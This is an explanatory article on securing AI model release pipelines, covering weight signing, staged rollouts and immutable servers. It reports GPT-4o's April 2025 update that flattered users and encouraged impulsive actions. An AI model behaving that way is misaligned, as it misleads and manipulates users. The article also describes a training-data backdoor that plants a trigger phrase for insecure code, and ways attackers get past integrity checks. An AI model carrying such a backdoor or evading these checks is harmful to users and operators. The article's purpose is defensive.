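A thief can use a stolen long-lived private key for years. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* proposes signing models without such keys. The training job proves its identity to a certificate authority and receives a certificate that lasts just long enough to sign one model. The signature also goes into a public log, so an insider can't release a model in the company's name unnoticed. A company with secret models can run a private version of the system.

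### Linking training, testing and approval to one hash

A signature can cover a statement about a file as well as the file itself. CoSAI sorts such statements into integrity claims (this is the file), provenance claims (this process made it from these inputs) and property claims, such as a score on a test. The invented company could require a signed statement from each stage of a release, all about the same root hash:

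| Signer | Statement about root hash 7d2e... |
|---|---|
| Training job | This training code and this data produced it |
| Evaluation system | It passed the release tests, with these scores |
| Release manager | It may run as the public assistant |

The pipeline would deploy a model only if all three statements exist and carry the expected signatures. This stops a team from accidentally testing one checkpoint (a copy of the weights saved during training) and shipping another, which is a common mistake. It also stops an attacker who takes over only the training system from approving the resulting model.

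The scheme fails if engineers alter the file after testing it. Companies often quantize weights before deployment, which compresses them by storing each number with fewer bits. The compressed file has a different hash and may behave differently, so the tests and approval should apply to that file. Fine-tuning, or further training, also produces a new file that needs new signatures.

Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, examined 198 of the most-downloaded public repositories of compressed models and found none with a file that an outsider could recreate exactly from recorded information. One reason is that the file format has no place to record the compiler and processor settings, which can change the output. In a trial on four repositories, the information on the model pages wasn't enough to recreate the 4-bit files. After supplying two missing settings, Liu and Tsai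 recreated seven of eight compressed files bit for bit on ordinary PC processors. In public repositories, the person who compresses a model is usually not its developer. A company that compresses its own models can record the settings as it goes, so it should be able to recreate many more of its files exactly.

### Someone swaps the weights file

Suppose an attacker gets write access to the invented company's storage and wants the assistant to run different weights. The configuration now lists the root hash of the approved release next to its name.

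| What the attacker does | What happens |
|---|---|
| Replaces the file in storage | The hash doesn't match, so the server won't load the file |
| Replaces the file and proposes a configuration edit with the new hash | The edit needs a second person's approval, and the new hash has no test results or release approval |
| Puts back assistant-v5, an old release with weaker refusals | A check for a valid signature passes it, but a check for the exact hash blocks it |
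| Replaces the copy on a server's disk after the server has checked it | The swap works unless the server checks again just before loading |
| Replaces the file after training but before signing | The swap works, because the signature then covers the wrong file |
| Edits the template that lays out each conversation for the model | The edit works if the signature covers only the weights |
| Changes the numbers in the memory of a running server | The change works, because no file has changed |

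CoSAI's recommendations on timing address two of these gaps. The training system should sign the file as soon as it produces it, because an insider could alter the weights between training and publication. Servers should verify the file immediately before loading it into memory.

An attacker who swaps the weights file may slowly take the service offline even if the check catches the swap. All 400 servers have the approved weights in memory and keep answering, but any server that restarts will reject the file in storage and stay down. The company therefore needs a clean copy of the weights that the same attacker can't overwrite.

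The check also depends on the software that performs it, because someone who can alter the serving software on a machine can remove the comparison. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) criticises current practice for checking the model file but neglecting the rest of the execution environment. Hardware attestation, which a later section covers with immutable servers, is meant to fill this gap.

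### When the pipeline is the only way in

These measures make the pipeline a more attractive target, because anything it signs looks legitimate. The SolarWinds attackers broke into the company's build platform and added malicious code during each build.

SLSA accepts this concentration because a company can examine and harden a few platforms far more thoroughly than it can vouch for everyone with upload rights. Whether the trade pays off depends on how well the company protects the pipeline. With two accounts needed for every edit, the earlier calculation put the risk from stolen credentials at 0.9%. If the pipeline itself has a chance *q* of being captured in the same period, and the two risks are independent, the total is

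1 − 0.991 × (1 − *q*)

At *q* = 12%, this comes to about 13%, the same as when any one of the 140 accounts was enough, so a badly protected pipeline can cancel the whole gain.

### The TanStack attack

In May 2026, an attacker took control of the release pipeline of TanStack, a group of open-source JavaScript libraries. InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026) summarises the project's postmortem, and SLSA (2026) analyses the technical steps.

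On 10 May the attacker proposed a harmless-looking change to TanStack, whose automation ran the proposed code with the real repository's permissions without anyone merging it. The code planted files in a cache, a store of downloaded libraries that later builds reuse. The next day maintainers merged unrelated changes, and the release build loaded the poisoned cache. The attacker's code then searched the build machine's memory for the token that identified the build to npm, the JavaScript package registry. It used the token to publish 84 malicious versions of 42 packages in six minutes.

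All 84 packages had valid signed provenance that listed the correct repository, workflow and branch, so a check of who built them and from which repository would have accepted them. The malware in them stole cloud and developer credentials from machines that installed them, and it spread to more than 170 packages, including some under Mistral AI's name.

TanStack learned of the attack from outside researchers, who noticed it within about 20 minutes. The quick detection was partly luck, because the malware had accidentally broken the project's tests. TanStack conceded that the attack could otherwise have gone unnoticed for much longer. Both builds that published the malicious packages had failed, so an alert for packages published by failed builds would have exposed the attack within minutes.

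The attack also reached OpenAI. *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) reports that the malware infected two employees' devices and stole some credentials from internal code repositories, which contained the certificates OpenAI uses to sign its apps. The company found no evidence of altered software or harm to its production systems, but it replaced the certificates, so Mac users had to update their apps.

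OpenAI had replaced its Mac signing certificate only a month earlier. According to OpenAI's *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (2026), an automated job for signing Mac apps had downloaded and run a malicious version of Axios, a common library. The job had access to the certificate, but OpenAI concluded that the malware had probably not taken it. The company then began rolling out stricter rules for installing packages, but the two devices in the May attack had not yet received them. Both incidents concerned apps that people install, and OpenAI reported no effect on model weights.

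### Making one captured system insufficient

Several news reports said that the TanStack packages met SLSA build level 3. The SLSA project says that the build platform reached only level 2, and that a level 3 platform would have stopped the attack. The project has an interest in defending its standard, but the written requirements support its claim. Level 3 forbids one build from poisoning another's cache and forbids build steps from reaching the signing secrets, and the attacker needed to do both.

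Isolated builders have limits too. SLSA acknowledges that its levels don't cover the unsafe setting that let strangers' code run. They also don't help if the source or the build instructions are malicious. On GitHub, developers can reach level 3 by using shared build instructions that they don't control, but then they have to trust whoever does.

Separating roles limits what an attacker gains from any single system. At the invented company, the build system should not be able to approve source changes, and the people who run it should not be able to edit the deployment policy on their own. Signing should happen in a separate system with its own administrators and keys. That system should run as little outside code as possible, since OpenAI's signing job was exposed when it downloaded a library. Before signing, the system can check the provenance, the test results and the approval, so that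 a compromised build system alone can't put its output into production.

Reproducible builds allow a check that doesn't require trusting the original builder. A second team builds the same source on separate machines and compares hashes. If an attacker has altered one build, the hashes differ. For instance, a separate builder would not have shared TanStack's cache. Making builds reproducible takes a lot of engineering, because timestamps and other small variations also change the hash. Still, Liu and Tsai report that more than 96% of the packages in one release of Debian, a Linux system, are now reproducible.

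Reproducible builds can't detect a malicious library that both teams download. They also don't work well for weights, since few companies would pay for a second full training run, and parallel arithmetic on GPUs often makes exact repetition difficult. A company could still use them for the serving image and for compressing the weights.

### Hidden behaviour in correctly signed weights

A valid signature shows where a file came from. It gives no information about whether training put a hidden behaviour into the model.

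Suppose an attacker slips conversations into the training data that teach the model to write insecure code whenever a certain phrase appears. The training job signs the resulting weights. The release tests don't include the phrase, so the model passes and a manager approves it. All 400 servers then load exactly the file the company approved, including the hidden behaviour.

Liu and Tsai state that their method has the same limit, because an honest conversion of a malicious source model reproduces it perfectly. *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition* (2026) warns more broadly against treating signed provenance as proof of human authority or system safety. A signed test score doesn't remove the problem, because its reliability depends on the quality of the test.

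Provenance helps once someone discovers the behaviour. If the signed records list each model's training data, investigators can trace the fault to its source and find every other model the company trained on the same data.

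## Staged rollout and automatic rollback

An approved and correctly signed change can still be bad, and automation spreads bad changes as fast as good ones. An engineer editing machines by hand might break ten before noticing, while the invented company's pipeline can put the same fault on all 400 servers within minutes.

Cloudflare, which carries traffic between users and many websites, had an outage of this kind in February 2026. Tuber and Trumic (2026), in *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026*, trace it to an attempt to automate risky manual work. Some customers bring their own internet addresses to Cloudflare. Staff had been removing unwanted ones by hand, so engineers wrote a task to do it. The task was supposed to fetch only the addresses awaiting deletion, but its query left a value blank, so it fetched all of these customers' addresses and began deleting them. By the time an engineer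 stopped it 50 minutes later, it had withdrawn about 1,100 address blocks, a quarter of the total. It had not reached the rest because it worked through the list gradually.

### From four servers to four hundred

In a staged rollout, the pipeline releases a change to a few machines first and widens the release only if checks pass. For example, to replace serving-v212 with serving-v213, the pipeline first installs the new image on four servers, called canaries. The other 396 keep the old image and act as a control group.

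Monitoring software compares health signals from the two groups, such as failed requests, response times, memory use and crashes. Both groups have to run at the same time, since an error rate that is normal at the evening peak may be alarming at four in the morning. Google Cloud automates this comparison for its own releases with an analysis service that returns a pass or a fail. A fail pauses or reverses the rollout. Google also monitors groups of customers with similar workloads separately, because the overall average can hide a fault that affects only one kind of customer.

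If the signals stay healthy for a set waiting time, or "bake time", the pipeline moves on to 40 servers, then 200, then all 400. A Google Cloud rollout typically takes a week, and no new stage starts at night or at the weekend. According to Graphite, AWS waits at least one hour after a single-machine stage, 12 hours after the first region and two to four hours after each later one. AWS's pipelines also wait for a minimum number of requests, because an hour in which nobody uses a feature gives no evidence about it.

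If a check fails, the pipeline restores the last known good version, here v212, on the servers it changed, so the company must keep the old image and the old weights ready to load. The pipeline must also revert the configuration file, or the reconciliation loop will reinstall v213.

### How many requests it takes to find a fault

The first section's formula for people's mistakes also works for failed requests. If a fault makes each request fail with probability *q*, independently of the others, the chance of seeing at least one failure in *n* requests is

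1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*

For a 95% chance, *n* has to be about 3/*q*. A fault that breaks 0.1% of requests therefore takes about 3,000 requests to find.

The invented assistant receives 200 requests a second, which is one every two seconds for each server. Four canaries get through 3,000 requests in 25 minutes. Longer waits and more servers expose rarer faults:

| Servers with v213 | Wait | Requests in that time | Rarest fault with a 95% chance of appearing |
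|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 12 hours | 86,400 | 1 request in 29,000 |
| 40 | 4 hours | 288,000 | 1 request in 96,000 |
| 200 | 4 hours | 1,440,000 | 1 request in 480,000 |

It is easier to see a failure than to tell whether the new version caused it, because healthy services have failures too. If 0.5% of requests fail under v212 anyway, the 0.1% fault raises the rate to 0.6%. The canaries need about 59,000 requests, or just over eight hours of traffic, to have a 95% chance of catching that rise with a 5% chance of a false alarm.

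Each added check also raises the chance of a false alarm. If the pipeline checks 20 independent signals and each has a 5% chance of a false alarm, a good release fails at least one check 64% of the time. Google's *Canarying Releases* says a canary process should catch bad releases with high confidence and also pass good ones. Stricter thresholds reduce false alarms but require even more canary requests.

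Some faults appear only at scale. Suppose v213 reads each conversation from a shared database twice instead of once. The load on the database rises by 1% with four servers on the new version, 10% with 40, and 50% with 200. If the database can take 40% more than usual, the first two stages pass and the third brings down the whole service. Comparing canaries with the control group won't reveal the cause, because the old servers use the same database and fail as well, so the company has to monitor the database directly.

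Other faults take time to appear. A memory leak that fills a server's memory after 30 hours would pass all three stages, which last 20 hours in total. OpenAI's December 2024 outage (covered in the section on break-glass access) involved both scale and delay.

*Azure Front Door* (Tiwari, Srivastava and Chawla, 2025) describes a delayed fault in the Microsoft service of that name, which receives requests around the world and passes them to customers' applications. On 29 October 2025, a sequence of customer configuration changes produced incompatible data. The data passed every staged health check and reached the whole network, and the system saved it as the new last known good version. The servers crashed afterwards, while clearing out old data in the background. By then, the version that Microsoft kept for emergencies also contained the fault.

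Recovery took about 4.5 hours. In *Azure Front Door*, Tiwari, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) attribute the delay to a further defect that made servers discard their stored configurations. The servers then had to rebuild those configurations for hundreds of thousands of customers. Microsoft now makes servers finish processing a configuration before they report success. Each server also has a spare process, the "Food Taster", that loads every new configuration before the processes that serve users do. When engineers gave it a faulty configuration in a January 2026 drill, it crashed, the update stopped within about five seconds, and customers' traffic was unaffected.

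### Cloudflare's outage of 18 November 2025

Cloudflare staged its software releases but not its configuration, and in November 2025 a data file took down much of its network. Cloudflare (2025) published a detailed account the same day.

The company uses a machine-learning model to score how likely each request is to come from a bot. The model depends on a file that lists its features, which are the request traits it considers. Software rebuilt this file from a database every five minutes and sent it to the whole network so the model could keep up with new attacks.

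At 11:05 UTC, engineers changed the permissions in that database, partly to improve security. The query that built the feature file listed a table's columns without specifying the database. Under the new permissions, it also returned the columns of the underlying tables, and the file more than doubled in size. Cloudflare's servers reserved memory for at most 200 features, well above the 60 or so in use. When the file exceeded that limit, the newer version of the server software crashed instead of rejecting it, and requests that depended on the bot model returned errors. The older version kept running but gave every visitor a score of zero, so websites that blocked bots could turn away many real people.

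By 11:28 customers' websites were failing. The cause was hard to find, partly because the engineers were rolling out the permission change gradually. Each new file was good or bad depending on which part of the database produced it, so the network kept recovering and failing again, which looked like an attack. Cloudflare's status page, which runs on separate infrastructure, also went down by coincidence and strengthened that suspicion.

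Cloudflare's engineers focused for the first hour and a half on a storage service that was showing symptoms. At 13:05 they reduced the damage by routing two services around the faulty software. At 13:37 they began work on restoring an earlier version of the file, and at 14:24 they stopped producing new versions. Most traffic was flowing again at 14:30, once the good file had reached the network, and everything was back to normal at 17:06. Cloudflare called the outage its worst since 2019.

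A canary would have found this fault almost immediately. Nearly every affected request failed (*q* was close to 1), so a handful of requests on one server would have been enough. *Code Orange* (2025) explains that Cloudflare released new software first to employees' traffic, then to free users and then to growing shares of customers, and automatically reversed the release if something looked wrong. But configuration changes reached 90% of servers within seconds. Cloudflare had valued that speed for responding to attacks, but conceded that it was rarely necessary.

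### Cloudflare's configuration rollout system

In 2026 Cloudflare completed a remedy built around a system called Snapstone. A team chooses a unit of configuration, such as a data file or an on/off switch. Snapstone packages each change to that unit, releases the package gradually, monitors health in real time and automatically reverts the change if there is a problem. Teams could release configuration changes gradually before Snapstone, but each team had to do much of the work itself, so many changes went out all at once.

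Cloudflare also changed its servers to keep using the old configuration where possible when they can't read a new file, which the company calls failing stale. If there is no old configuration, they either fail open, letting traffic through without the check, or fail closed, blocking it. Cloudflare chose to fail open for bot scores, since an unscored visitor does less harm than an unreachable website. The choice is harder for the invented company's safety filter. If a server has no usable threshold, failing open sends unfiltered answers to users, while failing closed takes that server out of service. For a model that could give dangerous help, failing closed is probably better.

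Cloudflare now releases changes to Workers, its service for running customers' programs, to free customers first. It started more than 50 such deployments in one week. But free customers may not use the features large businesses depend on, so the first stage can miss faults that matter to paying customers.

As of late October 2026, Cloudflare's list of outage posts included no later global Cloudflare outage. This is encouraging, but it is weak evidence because the company had gone more than six years before November 2025 without an outage that stopped most of its core traffic. Cloudflare also says only that internal configuration changes go out gradually "in most cases".

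### When answers get worse but servers look healthy

Cloudflare's servers returned error codes, which software can count. A model that has started giving worse answers still responds on time and without error codes, so none of the usual signals triggers a rollback.

Anthropic normally runs benchmarks, safety evaluations and performance checks, and deploys to canary groups first, but three faults got past these checks in August and September 2025. The evaluations didn't detect the decline in Claude's responses, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes and can still answer a test question correctly. Privacy controls also limited which conversations engineers could read, and the symptoms differed between hardware platforms. Complaints jumped on 29 August, but the engineers didn't immediately connect them with that day's routine load-balancing change. One of the three faults,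 in routing, began on 5 August, and Anthropic deployed the fix on 4 September.

That fault also violated the assumption that failures are independent. Once a conversation reached a wrong server, its later messages were likely to go there too. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one misrouted message, and some had many. When failures cluster, canaries need more requests than the formula gives.

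A faulty release takes longer to detect from user ratings than from error codes. Suppose v213 spoils 0.8% of the invented assistant's answers. Users rate one answer in 100, and they mark down 5% of the good answers and half of the spoiled ones. The share of bad ratings rises from 5% to about 5.4%. Detecting that rise with the same error margins as before takes about 41,000 ratings, or 4.1 million requests, which four canaries would need more than three weeks to serve. If the same 0.8% of requests crashed instead, and there were no other crashes, the fault would probably be detectable on the canaries in about three minutes.

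Anthropic responded with evaluations that distinguish working from broken versions more reliably. It also promised to run quality evaluations continuously on production systems, which can catch a routing fault that grows after release. It added a test for the stray Thai and Chinese characters to the deployment process.

OpenAI's mistake with GPT-4o came from misleading signals, which better statistics would not have fixed. On 24 and 25 April 2025, the company released an update that made the model flatter users, fuel their anger and encourage impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the offline tests generally looked good, as did an A/B test in which a small number of users tried the new version. Some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because users seemed to like it, and later called this the wrong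 decision.

Part of the new training had rewarded the model for users' thumbs-up ratings, which OpenAI believes can favour agreeable answers. The A/B test relied partly on the same ratings. A model will tend to do well on a test that measures what its training rewarded, and a larger sample only makes that result look more certain. The changes in the update had also looked beneficial when OpenAI tested them separately. The company thinks the combination may have caused the trouble, so tests of the finished model mattered most.

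OpenAI's release process had no specific test for sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. OpenAI said it would add one, give more weight to hands-on testing and block launches over behaviour problems even when metrics looked good. It also planned to let some users opt in to early versions. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* put ChatGPT's weekly users at 500 million, so even a rollout stage limited to 1% of them would have reached five million people.

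Claude Code's decline in spring 2026 was a third case. Besides the prompt line described earlier, Anthropic lowered the tool's default reasoning effort on 4 March, after internal tests showed only slightly worse results and much shorter waits. It reversed the change on 7 April after users complained. From 26 March to 10 April, the caching bug kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning in sessions left idle for more than an hour. Two unrelated experiments made the bug hard for staff to reproduce.

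Anthropic said more of its staff would use the exact public version of Claude Code. It also promised to run a broad set of tests on each model for every prompt change, and to add waiting periods and gradual rollouts for changes that might make the model less capable.

One signal that might have helped is how often the model reads before it edits. InfoQ (2026) reports that Stella Laurenzo, an outside user, analysed 6,852 Claude Code session files containing 234,760 tool calls (actions such as reading or editing a file) and found that Claude had shifted from researching first towards editing first. Anthropic's account doesn't confirm all of Laurenzo's claims, but software can count how often a model reads before it edits without judging the finished answer, so a pipeline could compare that count between canaries and the control group.

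### Urgent fixes

A week is too long to wait for a fix if users have discovered how to get dangerous instructions out of the assistant. A half-finished rollout also protects less than it seems to. If half the servers have the fix and each request goes to a random server, an attacker who tries five times has a 97% chance of reaching an unfixed one.

However, skipping the stages has itself caused outages. On 5 December 2025, Cloudflare was protecting customers from a serious flaw in React, a popular tool for building websites (Cloudflare, 2025). Engineers rolled out the main change gradually, then noticed that an internal testing tool didn't support it. They turned the tool off through the global configuration system, which reached every server within seconds. They followed the standard procedure for this kind of off switch, but nobody had used the switch on that type of rule before, and doing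 so triggered an old bug. Websites that accounted for about 28% of Cloudflare's web traffic returned errors for about 25 minutes. Cloudflare had not yet finished the changes it promised after its November outage.

Microsoft had a similar problem on 9 October 2025. Tiwari and colleagues report that Azure Front Door's protection system had blocked some faulty data, but engineers bypassed the system during a manual clean-up and caused an outage, mainly in Europe and Africa. The practices to avoid in AWS's *REL08-BP05 Deploy changes with automation* include manual emergency workflows that skip steps.

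A faster staged rollout is usually a better answer. The invented company could put an urgent fix on four servers for two minutes and then on 40 for five minutes. These stages cover 240 and 6,000 requests, so an immediate fault that affects at least 0.05% of requests has a 95% chance of appearing within seven minutes. Both of Cloudflare's global outages would have shown up much sooner, provided the canaries included the affected software and settings. The company gives up some protection against rare and delayed faults, but it can keep monitoring for them after the release.

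Microsoft's Azure Front Door used to spread customers' configuration changes in five to ten minutes. After the October outages, Microsoft slowed this to about 45 minutes, which also delayed customers who wanted to block an attack. Tiwari and colleagues reported that by March 2026, with the Food Taster in place, the time was down to about 20 minutes.

### When a rollback does harm

Google Cloud tells incident responders to roll back a recent release if they can't rule it out as the cause. This is a sensible default because Google has found that a bad rollout is the most likely cause of an incident, although some rollbacks create new problems.

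Suppose v213 saves conversations in a new format that v212 can't read. After a rollback, users can't open their recent conversations. The same thing can happen during the rollout, when both versions are running and a user moves between them. AWS therefore checks every revision for backward compatibility, including whether old and new versions can read each other's data. Engineers can change the format in two releases. The first reads both formats but still writes the old one, and the second starts writing the new one. If they roll back the second release, the first can still read every conversation.

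Reverting code also doesn't undo what the code has already done. When Cloudflare stopped its clean-up task in February 2026, this didn't restore the addresses the task had deleted. Tuber and Trumic report that many customers could restore theirs from a control panel, but about 300 address blocks had lost other settings too. Engineers finished restoring those about five hours after the deletions began. Cloudflare planned to keep snapshots it could restore quickly and to add an automatic stop for changes that happen too fast or too broadly, similar to the limits on operators' actions described in a later section.

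A rollback may reopen a security hole. If v213 fixed one but made answers slower, an automatic rollback triggered by response times would bring the hole back. The pipeline needs a list of versions it must never restore. If the list blocks a rollback, engineers have to repair v213 or release v214.

Going back to an earlier model can also be slow. OpenAI edited GPT-4o's system prompt late on Sunday 27 April to reduce the harm quickly, and started a full rollback the next day. The rollback took about 24 hours because the company wanted to keep the service stable and avoid introducing new problems. If the invented company reloaded the old weights on all 400 servers at once, nobody could use the assistant until the weights had loaded. Reloading 40 servers at a time would keep 90% of them running, but at 15 minutes a batch the rollback would take two and a half hours.

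## Immutable servers without remote login

Staged rollout protects only against bad changes that go through the pipeline. An engineer who logs in to one of the invented company's 400 servers can replace a program there without a canary test. Operators can prevent this by running servers that nobody edits or logs in to.

The idea got its name in June 2013, when Kief Morris, a consultant at the software firm ThoughtWorks, described "immutable servers" and the programmer Chad Fowler published an essay on immutable infrastructure. Morris pointed out that configuration tools manage only part of a server, so the rest can still drift. Fowler complained that old servers collect years of small fixes until nobody dares to rebuild them. He took the word "immutable" from programming, where an immutable value never changes after it is created.

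### Replacing servers instead of repairing them

The build system makes each image, such as serving-v213, once, and every server starts from it with a read-only disk. To move to v214, engineers start servers from the new image, shift traffic to them and shut down the old ones. To replace a physical GPU server, engineers usually wipe it and restart it from the new image.

Shutting down a server discards whatever it has written, so anything worth keeping has to be stored elsewhere. The invented company keeps conversations in a database, logs in a separate log store and the master copy of the weights in protected storage.

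Servers that engineers update in place drift apart even if nobody does anything wrong. Suppose each update silently fails on 0.5% of servers, independently of earlier failures. After 50 updates, the share of servers that have missed at least one is

1 − 0.995^50 ≈ 22%

or about 89 of the 400. Those 89 differ in many ways, since each has missed its own set of updates. With replacement, a server either starts from the complete new image or doesn't start, and engineers notice a server that is down.

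Manual edits to a server also don't last. They can't be saved to the read-only disk, and edits in memory disappear at the next restart. If the company restarts every server at least once a week, no edit lasts more than a week. A reconciliation loop works faster, but it only corrects settings that are in the configuration files, while a restart from a clean image also removes programs the files don't mention. However, an attacker who got in through a flaw in the image can use the same flaw again after the restart.

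### How a server enforces this

"Read-only" may be just a setting that an administrator can reverse. Enforcing it requires several layers, which take effect in the following order as a server starts and joins the service.

With **secure boot**, a chip in the server holds a public key that software can't alter. When the machine powers on, code fixed in the chip checks the signature on the boot loader, the small program that starts the operating system. The boot loader then checks the kernel, which is the operating system's core, and later stages are checked the same way. If a check fails, the machine doesn't start.

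**A verified disk.** The build system hashes the disk in small blocks and signs a root hash, much as it does for the weights. The kernel checks each block whenever it reads one, so an altered block causes an error. Checking the whole disk at startup would be slow and would miss later changes. If the weights are on a verified disk, the block checks also stop the attacker in the previous example who swapped the file after the server had checked it.

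A program could still download new code into memory and run it. To prevent this, the operating system runs only code whose hash is on a signed list, and it stops programs from turning data into code.

Engineers leave shells, debuggers and remote-login software out of the server image. A shell would be an approved program, so the permitted-code list wouldn't stop anyone from misusing it. A debugger could change numbers in a running program's memory, including the filter threshold.

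**Attestation.** So far, only the server itself knows that it started correctly. To convince other machines, it records the hash of each component in a register on a security chip as it starts. Software can't set this register to a value of its choice. It can only extend it:

new value = hash(old value, hash of the next component)

The final value therefore depends on every component and on their order, and only a restart clears it. To check the value, another machine sends a random number. The security chip signs that number together with the register's value, and the other machine compares the value with the expected one for v213. The random number stops an attacker from replaying an old response.

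**Key release.** Attestation alone doesn't stop an altered server from using the weights. The invented company can encrypt its weights and have a key service give the decryption key only to servers that attest to an approved image. If an attacker removes the hash comparison from the serving software, the measurement changes, so the server doesn't get the key and can't read the weights.

### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

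Apple introduced Private Cloud Compute in 2024 for AI requests that are too demanding for an iPhone, iPad or Mac. The company mainly wanted to stop its own staff, and anyone who steals their credentials, from reading users' data. Most of the measures also stop people from changing the servers. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* sets five requirements:

| Requirement | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Stateless computation | Servers use personal data only to answer the request, and keep none of it afterwards |
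| Enforceable guarantees | Technical limits provide the protection, without relying on outside components such as load balancers |
| No privileged runtime access | Staff have no special way in, even during an outage, and can't load software that would create one |
| Non-targetability | Nobody can attack one chosen user without a broad attack on the whole system |
| Verifiable transparency | Outside researchers can inspect the software and confirm that production runs the same software |

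The third requirement addresses emergency logins. Apple argues that even well-designed access controls can do little to limit what administrators do once they are logged in. For instance, an administrator may accidentally copy users' data while backing up a failing server. The section on break-glass access covers whether an operator can do without emergency access.

The servers use Apple's own chips and a cut-down operating system based on iOS and macOS. Apple signs the list of permitted code and approves it for each server. A separate security processor, the Secure Enclave, loads the list, and nothing can add to it while the server runs. The image has no remote shell, debugging tools or general logging system. Only log entries and metrics that Apple has specified and audited in advance can leave the server. The Secure Enclave also generates new random encryption keys for the data disk at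 every restart, so data written before the restart becomes unreadable.

The user's device does the job of the invented company's key service. It gets a list of available servers and checks each one's attestation against a public log of Apple's software releases. It then encrypts the request so that only servers running listed software can read it. If Apple started an unlisted image on a server, devices would not send that server any data. The load balancers between devices and servers can't decrypt the data they pass on.

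To meet the fourth requirement, Apple hides who sent each request. An outside company relays the requests, which conceals the user's internet address, and each request carries a single-use credential that doesn't identify anyone. The device also encrypts each request for only a few randomly chosen servers, so an attacker who controls one server will read some people's requests but can't choose whose. If the device picks 5 out of 1,000 servers and the attacker controls one of the 1,000, the attacker can decrypt any given request with a probability of 0.5%. Over 100 requests from the same person, the chance of decrypting at least one is 1 − 0.995^100, or about 39%.

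### The extension to Google Cloud

In June 2026 Apple extended the service to Google's data centres for its most demanding work, such as complex reasoning and agents that use tools. The servers there have Intel processors and NVIDIA GPUs, so Apple could no longer rely on its own chips.

Outside Apple's own data centers, Private Cloud Compute relies partly on confidential computing, in which the hardware encrypts the memory of a virtual machine (a simulated computer inside a physical one) so that whoever runs the physical machine can't read it. Converge Digest's *Apple Extends Private Cloud Compute Beyond Apple Data Centers* (2026) reports that Ivan Krstić, Apple's head of security engineering, argued that this is not enough by itself. According to Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, the rules on transparency and privileged access therefore apply to every layer, from the firmware and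 Google's host software up to the applications. *Powering the next era of Confidential AI* (Patil and Lagar-Cavilla, 2026) adds that Apple and Google worked together on host software that is open source so that outsiders can inspect it.

Apple also keeps a ledger of every piece of Google hardware in the service, which makes it harder to add a tampered machine unnoticed. For components that could leak user data, the attestation depends on security chips or keys from at least two independent vendors, so an attacker who has broken one vendor's protection still can't fake it.

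Google owns the machines, but only Apple can approve the software that Apple devices will trust. Google can presumably still switch the machines off, which would interrupt the service without exposing anyone's data. Apple said in June that the full set of protections would arrive gradually during a summer preview, so the extension's first months are a poor test of the finished design.

### Amazon's Mantle

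Mantle is the software that runs models for Bedrock, AWS's service for renting access to models from many developers. According to AWS's *Exploring the zero operator access design of Mantle* (December 2025), no AWS operator can sign in to the machines or see a customer's prompts and answers. The machines have no SSH (the usual program for remote login), serial consoles or Session Manager (AWS's tool for opening a command line on a server). Staff manage the system through automation and restricted programming interfaces. AWS must sign every update to the inference software, and Mantle verifies the signature before deployment.

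Mantle runs on Nitro, AWS's server design, which puts storage and networking on cards separate from the main processor. *Overview of the AWS Nitro System* (Wilson, 2026) explains that the software that divides each machine into virtual machines has no shell either. For the parts of Mantle that handle weights and prompts, a security component called NitroTPM signs measurements of the software that has started.

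AWS began offering customers the same kind of attestation for their own servers in September 2025. Before that, customers could configure a server to lock out their own administrators but could not verify that a given server had that configuration, as AWS (2025) acknowledges.

The design now covers both of Bedrock's addresses for sending requests. Only one has "mantle" in its name, but both use the Mantle engine, according to AWS's *Inference endpoints supported by Amazon Bedrock*. Services that remove operators' logins can still differ in how long they keep data. Apple deletes the data after each answer, whereas, according to the same AWS page, one of Bedrock's interfaces stores responses by default so that a conversation can continue later.

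### What outsiders can check

Apple and AWS make similar claims about their staff, but Apple offers much more evidence that outsiders can examine.

| Question | Private Cloud Compute | Mantle |
|---|---|---|
| Which software runs in production? | The user's device checks it against a public log | AWS checks it, and its post describes no check for Bedrock customers |
| Does that software include remote login? | Researchers can search the published images | Customers rely on AWS |
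| Has anyone tampered with the hardware? | Users rely mainly on Apple, plus an outside observer and auditors | Customers rely on AWS |
| Does the company review a release properly before signing it? | Users rely on Apple | Customers rely on AWS |

Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* describes tools that let anyone with a recent Mac download a release, start it in a virtual machine and try to break it. Apple has also published the source code of some security-critical parts, including the program that filters logs. It offers up to $1 million to anyone who can run arbitrary code on the servers remotely, and up to $100,000 for running code that the attestation doesn't cover. Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues (2026) presented an academic analysis of the system, *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute*, at a security conference in June.

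flyingpenguin's blog post *Apple WWDC Announces Privacy Leap Off a Cliff* objects that the builds aren't reproducible, so nobody outside Apple can confirm that the published source matches the running software. The objection is fair, but it matters less here because Apple also publishes the finished images, and the attestation refers to those. Researchers can therefore examine exactly what runs, although finding a hidden flaw takes much longer in a finished program than in source code.

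The outside audits are limited in scope. Auditors report every quarter on how Apple sets up and verifies the servers, but Apple states that they give no opinion on its AI services. Wilson cites a 2023 review in which the security firm NCC Group affirmed AWS's claims about Nitro, but that was two years before AWS described Mantle. AWS has also written its limits on operator access into its service terms, which gives customers a legal claim but no way to detect a breach.

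In 2026 AWS added a component called the Nitro Isolation Engine, with a 330,000-line machine-checked proof that one virtual machine can't read or alter another's data through the engine. The proof is stronger evidence for that one property than any review, but it doesn't cover the inference software that AWS signs and runs inside the virtual machines.

Independent reviews of comparable services have found serious mistakes. The security firm Trail of Bits spent 12 weeks reviewing the system that lets WhatsApp summarise messages with AI without Meta being able to read them. Its report, *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2025), lists 28 issues, eight of them high-severity. One was that attestations weren't guaranteed to be fresh. If an attestation doesn't include a random number or something similar, an attacker may be able to present an old, valid one for a machine that has since changed.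 According to the firm's *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026), the high-severity flaws could have let attackers bypass the system's privacy guarantees. Meta fixed all 28 issues before launch, as CyberInsider's *WhatsApp Private Inference pre-launch audit uncovered critical flaws* (2026) reports.

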